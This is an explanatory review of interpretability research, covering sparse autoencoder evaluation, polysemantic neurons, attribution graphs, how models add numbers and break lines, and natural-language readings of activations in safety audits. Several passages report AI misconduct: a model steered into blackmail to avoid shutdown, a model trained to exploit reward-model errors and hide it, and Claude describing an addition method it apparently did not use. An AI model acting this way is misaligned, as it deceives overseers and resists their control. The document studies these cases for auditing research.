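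Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-weight Llama model name them and take the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance, which shows that the test can return a low score when there is nothing to name. Other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

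This probably happens because a random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, and different words into different patterns. Most words are rare, so an autoencoder can give a word like "serendipitous" its own feature, which will almost never activate. The label "the word serendipitous" is then correct and scores well, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned to do with it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this structure in language or add to it.

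They did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many distinct words, or pieces of words, each feature responded to. They used entropy, which is zero bits for a feature that responds to one word and three bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because a label for a single word is at least as easy to test as a label for an abstract idea, and probably easier.

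Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from a high average score whether a sparse autoencoder has found what a trained model learned, and that they should routinely run a random network alongside the real one. They still accept that some features clearly come from learned computation, and they allow that features found in a random network may be faithful to the simple computation it performs.

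The scores sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and earlier researchers had told trained and random single-layer networks apart. Autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from untrained ones. But the gap in scores between trained and random language models narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for auditors, who have to judge models far larger than any of these.

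### The same label with a different effect

A feature's label can be accurate but still misleading, even in a fully trained model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" in similar passages, most of them about computer code, and both seemed to make green-related words more likely. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

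The researchers then looked at which later features each one fed into. The ineffective feature led mostly to features for the six-character hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. The effective one led to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". This suggested that the ineffective feature should matter when someone asks for the code for green. When the researchers inhibited it on that question, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

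A small test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular question, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What Claude could see for each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most active passages | 0.457 |
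| Also the words the feature makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Most active passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did little better than guessing when it had only the passages that researchers normally use to name features. Anthropic had chosen the groups because their members looked alike, so the usual labels will do better on most features. But an auditor may often face features that look alike. In a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, several features seemed to be about desperation. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 go through with the blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. That feature fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for talking about it.

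Labels for single neurons have the same weakness. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's main channel, so its output can be quite different from the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Someone who saw only the inputs might well think that the neuron represents both computer security and the Bible.

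### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is **polysemantic**. The most famous one is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at OpenAI presented it in a 2020 paper as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and this example did much to convince the field that neurons were the wrong thing to study.

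The usual explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents each one with a combination of neurons. In the toy example where "cat", "chair" and "bread" each have their own pair of units, three units provide only three pairs, but a hundred units provide 4,950. Concepts that occur together can be confused, because a cat on a chair activates all three units, and so does a cat with some bread. A network that stores concepts this way should therefore use the same neurons for concepts that rarely appear together, whether or not they have anything in common. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to separate these concepts.

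Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Many people treated the cause as settled. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* told newcomers that, as far as anyone could tell, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars was not responding to a feature they share.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the website of his employer, the interpretability company Goodfire. He argued that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and a car seen at an angle comes to a point. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours, but according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he saw the pattern in about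 five seconds once he asked what the images had in common.

The proposal fits more than the original cats and cars, since the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that round shapes have the opposite effect. In a 30 October revision, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

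Cammarata also argues against superposition itself, in a different way. The 2020 paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. If so, some later neuron should combine the dog neurons' outputs to recover the car. Cammarata reports that none does, and that he knows of no other such published circuit. This is better evidence than a new label because it concerns what the network does with the activations.

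Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements introduced since 2014 to help deep networks learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that he found easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 percent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated concepts share neurons because a network has too few, the smallest versions should have had many neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against superposition in InceptionV1, although it depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

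### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to **recursive generalization**. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

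Cammarata, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, describes a neuron in a large language model that responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and some encoded web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. He writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

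A reader of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made the same point with an example from physics. People who know about temperature but not entropy might find a neuron that tracks entropy. It becomes more active when a system warms up, and also when two separate gases mix. They would conclude that it responds to two unrelated things, because they lack the concept that connects warming and mixing.

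### From 1.7 percent to 90

In his essay, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of the **neuron poles** in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A neuron pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Because the activation multiplies a fixed vector, the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the network. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" does so when its activation is negative. If a neuron had unrelated functions when positive and when negative, Cammarata would count two poles with one function each, while someone counting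 whole neurons would count one neuron with two functions.

News reports compare the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2023 project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, and counted only whole neurons for which a short machine-written label accounted for more than half the variation in activation. The label "days of the week" in the earlier example would have failed. The new estimate concentrates on strong activations and allows for related offshoots. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Those weak responses would lower the score of the label "Titanic" under the older method, but the new estimate can count them as part of one main job.

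Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points either way. The network has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts. Nobody has separated those two causes. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on the threshold, and that he kept it in the essay only because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

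### The technical paper and the outside checks

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each word. The paper reports that most neurons have either a single role or one role whose effects far outweigh those of the others, and acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. It mainly groups a neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the network caused them and which later parts used them, and treats whether the activating texts look alike as a secondary question.

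This helps with the problem of the two "green" features, because the grouping depends on effects as well as inputs. The researchers also tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy, because random text is rarely about, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word pieces, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or wrong.

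Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, support part of this. In about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, though a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by their descriptions, their most active passages and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the descriptions must carry some information about what the neurons do.

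Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock algorithm and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. He called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

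Cammarata concedes some of this in his remarks about thresholds. He would presumably answer that the exact count matters less than why things share a neuron, since related meanings are much easier to work with than arbitrary ones. But "related" can also be interpreted loosely. The grouping by causes and effects in Tigges and colleagues is a better reply, because it gives critics something to measure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by an independent group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), announces a study that will test the 90 percent figure directly, but the group has not published the results.

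### Finding a theme or inventing one

The reinterpretation of the cat-and-car neuron shows that the older inference was weak. Researchers concluded that cats and cars had nothing in common because they could not see a common feature, and that failure was at least partly their own. But the same freedom to interpret that let Cammarata find a V shape would let a determined person find a theme in almost anything.

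Some neurons in image networks respond to both poetry and dice. This could be because they detect small black marks on a white background, but that explanation may be clever and still wrong.

Suppose someone looks at ten images that activate a neuron and tries a thousand themes, each of which would fit any given image half the time by chance. Each theme has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten, so on average about one of the thousand will fit even if the images have nothing in common. Trying more themes makes a false match more likely. New images provide a much better test, because a theme that fitted by luck has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten more. For the poetry-and-dice neuron, images of dominoes and sheet music would be good first tests.

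By this standard the V shape does fairly well. Flames and pool tables activate the neuron even though they are not cats or cars, and round shapes have the opposite effect. The evidence would be stronger if Cammarata had listed such images before looking at the activations. It would also help to test the shape separately from the animal. If a flat-faced Persian cat activates the neuron as strongly as a fox does, the V shape is not the whole explanation. The revision of 30 October says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which is consistent with this possibility.

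The method of Heap and colleagues suggests a further control for the larger claim about 90 percent of neuron poles. Researchers could create false neurons, each by mixing the passages that most activate two randomly chosen real neurons, and hide them among the real ones. If the same observers found one main function for most of the false neurons too, the 90 percent figure would mainly reflect the observers' imagination. Cammarata's case would be much stronger if they rejected nearly all of them. Tigges and colleagues do include random directions among their baselines, but false neurons would test the person or language model that names the neurons.

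A neuron's theme can also hold on ordinary text and fail elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people turned to interpretability because models behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. If so, the texts used to name a neuron may not be the ones an auditor is worried about.

### When every neuron has a name

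Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. People may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but he doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it and a neuron for socks are both active.

In a similar but less dramatic case, two teams studying group multiplication in neural networks described individual units correctly, but neither correctly understood how the units produced an answer together.

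In large models, the number of neurons to explain is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the blocks they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each word or word piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

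At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels behind a single word, and the labels would not describe how the neurons affect one another. An auditor could read the refusal formula's four hundred numbers in a few minutes, but would still have to run the formula to find out whether "weapons" outweighs "medical advice" in a particular request.

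## How language models add numbers and decide where to break a line

Even if we can name every neuron behind an answer, we may not know how the neurons produce it together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew **attribution graphs**, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the model's next word. Each node is a feature, and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activity.

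### A replacement for the model

The graphs describe a **replacement model**, not Claude itself. The researchers build it by training 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to replace the model's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and tested it on an 18-layer model.

The features don't reproduce the neurons' output perfectly, so the researchers work out what is missing on each prompt and add it back as an error node:

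output of the neurons = contributions of the active features + error

They also copy the real model's attention pattern (how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one) and hold it fixed. The replacement then gives the same answer as Claude on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error term would correct any difference, however bad the features were. Finally, the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least and group similar features by hand.

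One of the simplest graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin", alongside some shortcuts. The researchers then tested the graph on Claude itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made Claude answer "Sacramento".

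Some of these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers' technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. They also sometimes needed large changes to activations. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, they set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, which may put the network in a state it never enters on its own.

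Copying the attention pattern also means the graph can't explain it. When Claude looks for the opposite of "small", the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention goes, which Lindsey and colleagues present as a counterexample to their own method. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

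Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate measures how often the researchers felt they understood, not how often the explanations were correct. Some satisfying graphs may be wrong, and some of the others may be accurate but too complicated to follow.

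### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One works with rough sizes: a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other works with last digits: a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.

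Suppose "near 92" means 88 to 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The method needs no carrying, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with each last digit. The rough path's estimate only has to be within about five of the right answer.

This is easy to picture, and we can use it to predict errors. If the rough path failed badly, Claude should answer 85 or 105. If only the last-digit path failed, it should answer something like 93 or 96.

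The best evidence for the last-digit path comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

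When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. An auditor who relied on Claude's account would have accepted a clear description of a working method that Claude apparently did not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues had similar reasons to doubt that Llama 3.1 8B carries digits when it adds.

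### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more geometric account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three freely available models with 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

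a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is a position on a straight line. Each value of *T* adds a circle, and *a* goes around it once every *T* steps. The line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step lies directly above the one ten steps below. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use "helix" for the line combined with four independent circles, a shape nobody can picture.

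They propose that the models add by the clock method, which small networks use for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What the sum's angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
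| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

On the last circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a noisy network would get only a number's rough size from it. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. This split is similar to the two paths in Claude, although the models and methods are different.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the state for the right one. They measured how far this raised the right answer's score, first with the real state and then with the fitted helix in its place. For comparison, they also used a general-purpose summary of the same size, made from the directions in which the activations vary most. These are the shares of the real state's effect that each recovered in GPT-J, at the layer where it worked best:

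| Task | Helix | General-purpose summary |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix does better at addition and subtraction and worse at the other three tasks, so the model's states for numbers probably have some structure that the helix misses. As a control for the addition result, the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order. Patching it in had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

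GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of the sums right, and the patching experiments behind the 86 percent figure used only sums that it could do. An auditor therefore can't learn anything from that figure about the sums that go wrong. The evidence for the clock method is also weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for the clock mainly on the grounds that the final position holds a helix for a + b, but a network that uses the pizza method also ends up with the angle of the sum.

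*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Many neurons each promote the answers that fit a narrow rule. One neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05". The researchers assign it two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results with the digit pattern 005.

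The two accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that activates only near the top of a wave with period T = 10 would, if studied alone, seem to follow the rule "the answer ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark do use helices to model the input to individual neurons. But their 86 percent can't be compared with a share of neurons that follow rules, because it measures how much is preserved when a formula replaces one number's state.

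In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons whose contribution to the answer depends on the remainder when the sum is divided by n. They found strong ones for every last digit, one for odd sums and one for sums divisible by 5, but hardly any for other values of n. We would expect this from circles with T = 2, 5 and 10. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and they suspect that these track the rough size of the sum, as in Claude.

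No one would have found this result from the automatic labels for these neurons. The neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 did so almost perfectly, but its label is about the word "and" before lists.

### Measuring a line without seeing it

Researchers can compare how a model adds with a method taught at school. But *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a task that people do by eye, deciding where to break a line. Much text on the internet has line breaks at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict the breaks. However, a language model receives words and pieces of words as code numbers, with no indication of how many letters each contains.

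In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Adding it would bring the line to 52, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line. To do this, the model has to count the characters in the current line, find the maximum width from earlier lines, work out the space left and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet written.

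A weighted sum of activations accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the character count, even though the model does not store the count as a position on a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's state for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variation in those averages.

Because the curve bends through several dimensions, it keeps neighbouring counts apart while all of them stay at a similar distance from the centre. On a straight line, the model would have to either space the 150 counts so widely that the largest had very large activations, or pack them so closely that noise would blur them together. The curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them.

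A simplified version with a single circle shows how. Put the character count i at the angle iθ and the line width k at the angle kθ. An attention head, one of several parts of an attention step that work in parallel, turns the count forward by e characters and multiplies the matching coordinates:

cos(kθ)·cos((i + e)θ) + sin(kθ)·sin((i + e)θ) = cos((k − i − e)θ)

The result is greatest when k − i = e, that is, when exactly e characters are left. It depends only on the space left, so the same head works for lines of 50 or 120 characters.

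One head is not enough, because with e = 11 the formula gives the same value for 5 characters left as for 17, both of which are six away from 11. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of Claude's heads has trouble telling 5 from 17 in this way. Claude uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, and a head with e = 5 would easily separate the two cases. Together, the heads' outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that gives good resolution whenever the line is close to full.

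In the last step, near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a chart. A straight diagonal boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 on a measure of separation where guessing scores 0.5. Some of the error came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

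### Tests of the line-breaking account

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing Claude's state. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count made Claude much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether Claude started a new line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. A similar swap worked on the two dimensions that hold the space left on the line.

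Their most convincing test produced an error that nobody would have expected from the model's behaviour alone. The heads that measure a line normally attend to the previous line break. The researchers noticed that in records of code changes, the same heads attend to the symbols @@, which mark a place where counting might sensibly restart. When they inserted @@ into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Claude no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, such as >> and }}, and pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

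Someone who understood the mechanism could predict this kind of failure without running the model, which is what intuitive understanding is supposed to provide. They would need to know only that the heads detect a starting point and can misidentify it, not how the six-dimensional curve works.

Other parts of the mechanism can't be pictured this way. Unlike a ruler, the curve has ripples, so the state for one count resembles the states for nearby counts, differs from those further away, and somewhat resembles those further still. The researchers explain that ripples give the best approximation when 150 directions, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its near neighbours and repels all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. A reader can follow this argument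 and check the simulation without picturing the curve in six dimensions.

The counting is only partly intuitive. Each head involved roughly estimates the count from the number of words or word pieces since the last line break, at about four characters each, and corrects the estimate if they are unusually long or short. How the heads combine is harder to picture. Each head in the first layer moves the model's internal state almost along a straight line. Added together, these movements form a curve, and heads in the next layer sharpen it. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the count, and eleven in the first two layers account for 97 percent. Gurnee and colleagues call the counting mechanism the most complicated one they studied.

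The researchers could also have described the character count with ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. This would also be accurate, but it breaks one curve into many pieces and interactions, which they call a **complexity tax**. The geometric description was more useful for prediction. After finding one attention head that turns the curve, they correctly expected to find others. They had first tried to find the mechanism without features, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Even the features confused them at first, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on artificial text showed how they differed.

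Researchers do not yet know how far this geometry extends. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models on four other tasks, including tracking the depth of brackets and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when the model could read the quantity from the current word or symbol. When it had to combine information from several places or work out a meaning, the patterns had more dimensions or no coherent shape. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks, and that automatic labels can misdescribe features that track position in a line.

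Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths, how it handles uncertainty in its character count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

### How much a small circuit controls

Arora and colleagues, who work at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford, asked whether tracing needs specially trained features at all. They built circuits from a model's own neurons, which avoids the error nodes of a replacement model. One of their tests used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". They kept a chosen set of neurons, fixed all the others at their average activation and calculated

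share recovered = (P with the circuit − P with all neurons fixed) / (P in the full model − P with all neurons fixed)

where P is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly the whole preference. Fixing just those 200 removed nearly all of it.

The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the outputs match. The attention steps kept running normally, so the 200 neurons do not perform the task alone. Describing the connections between neurons also took far more components than listing the neurons. Starting from the thousand most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80 percent of the preference.

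They also repeated the Dallas example on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported in Claude, including Dallas, Texas and saying a capital. Strengthening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't affect the top answer.

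Surprisingly, changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most cases across 50 questions about state capitals. This is good evidence that the neuron helps determine what kind of answer the model gives, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model links Dallas to Texas.

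The 23 neurons are easy to interpret because the researchers chose them for their readable labels. That is a reasonable way to start, but the other 234 neurons also passed the test for influence on the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Some of the 234 may support the route through Texas, and others may belong to a shortcut that would still produce "Austin" if that route failed.

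The developer of the refusal formula could be in the same position. Suppose one of the formula's four hundred numbers were a clear signal for weapons, and changing that number alone switched most refusals on and off. An auditor could accept the claim about that number and use the number to monitor requests about weapons. The other 399 might still make the model comply when someone asks for instructions for making a weapon in a language the developer never tested.

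## Plain-English readings of activations in a safety audit

Planting a known flaw in a model lets researchers check whether auditors miss it, which they can't do in a real audit because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

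The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from an Oxford research group, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them. To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice a preference such as the one for chocolate.

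*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier successes at finding the model's objective depended on the autoencoder's training data. AI agents with a sparse autoencoder could find the objective if the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed if it had been trained on other text. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents.

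The same paper introduces the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a few short passages of English, so nobody has to label features first. Anthropic used it in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier audit of this kind, on Claude Opus 4, as a systematic investigation of tendencies such as sycophancy and hidden goals.

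### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from one layer at one point in a text. Language models first convert each word of their input into a list of numbers. The researchers replace one of these lists with h in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbaliser produces a text z of four or five short passages. The paper calls these texts explanations, but "readings" is a safer word because many of them only describe the input.

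The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It receives only the text z and computes R(z), a guess at the original activations. Training makes the average error small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

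The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser tries out readings, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that led to a small reconstruction error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. The two models could develop a private code. In early runs, some models began producing garbled text while the share of variance explained increased.

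Two additions keep the text readable. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 receives ordinary texts that break off at random points and lists what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this warm start, the reconstructions already explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from straying too far from the style it has learned. Paraphrasing the readings or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code hidden in the wording. But the readable style comes from imitating one model's guesses about what another model might be thinking, not from reducing the reconstruction error.

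### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the readings referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the reply still came in Russian. They then checked five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The readings kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

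According to the readings, the model persistently represented the user as really being a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Training on such examples would reward a model for guessing a user's "real" language from tiny cues. The researchers later found examples of this kind in the training data.

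The training data make the explanation in this case convincing, and would do so even if someone had simply guessed it. The readings were useful because they suggested a cause nobody had guessed. But they are the only evidence that the model represented the user as Russian. The training data don't settle whether it did, or whether it only represented Russian as the likely language of the reply.

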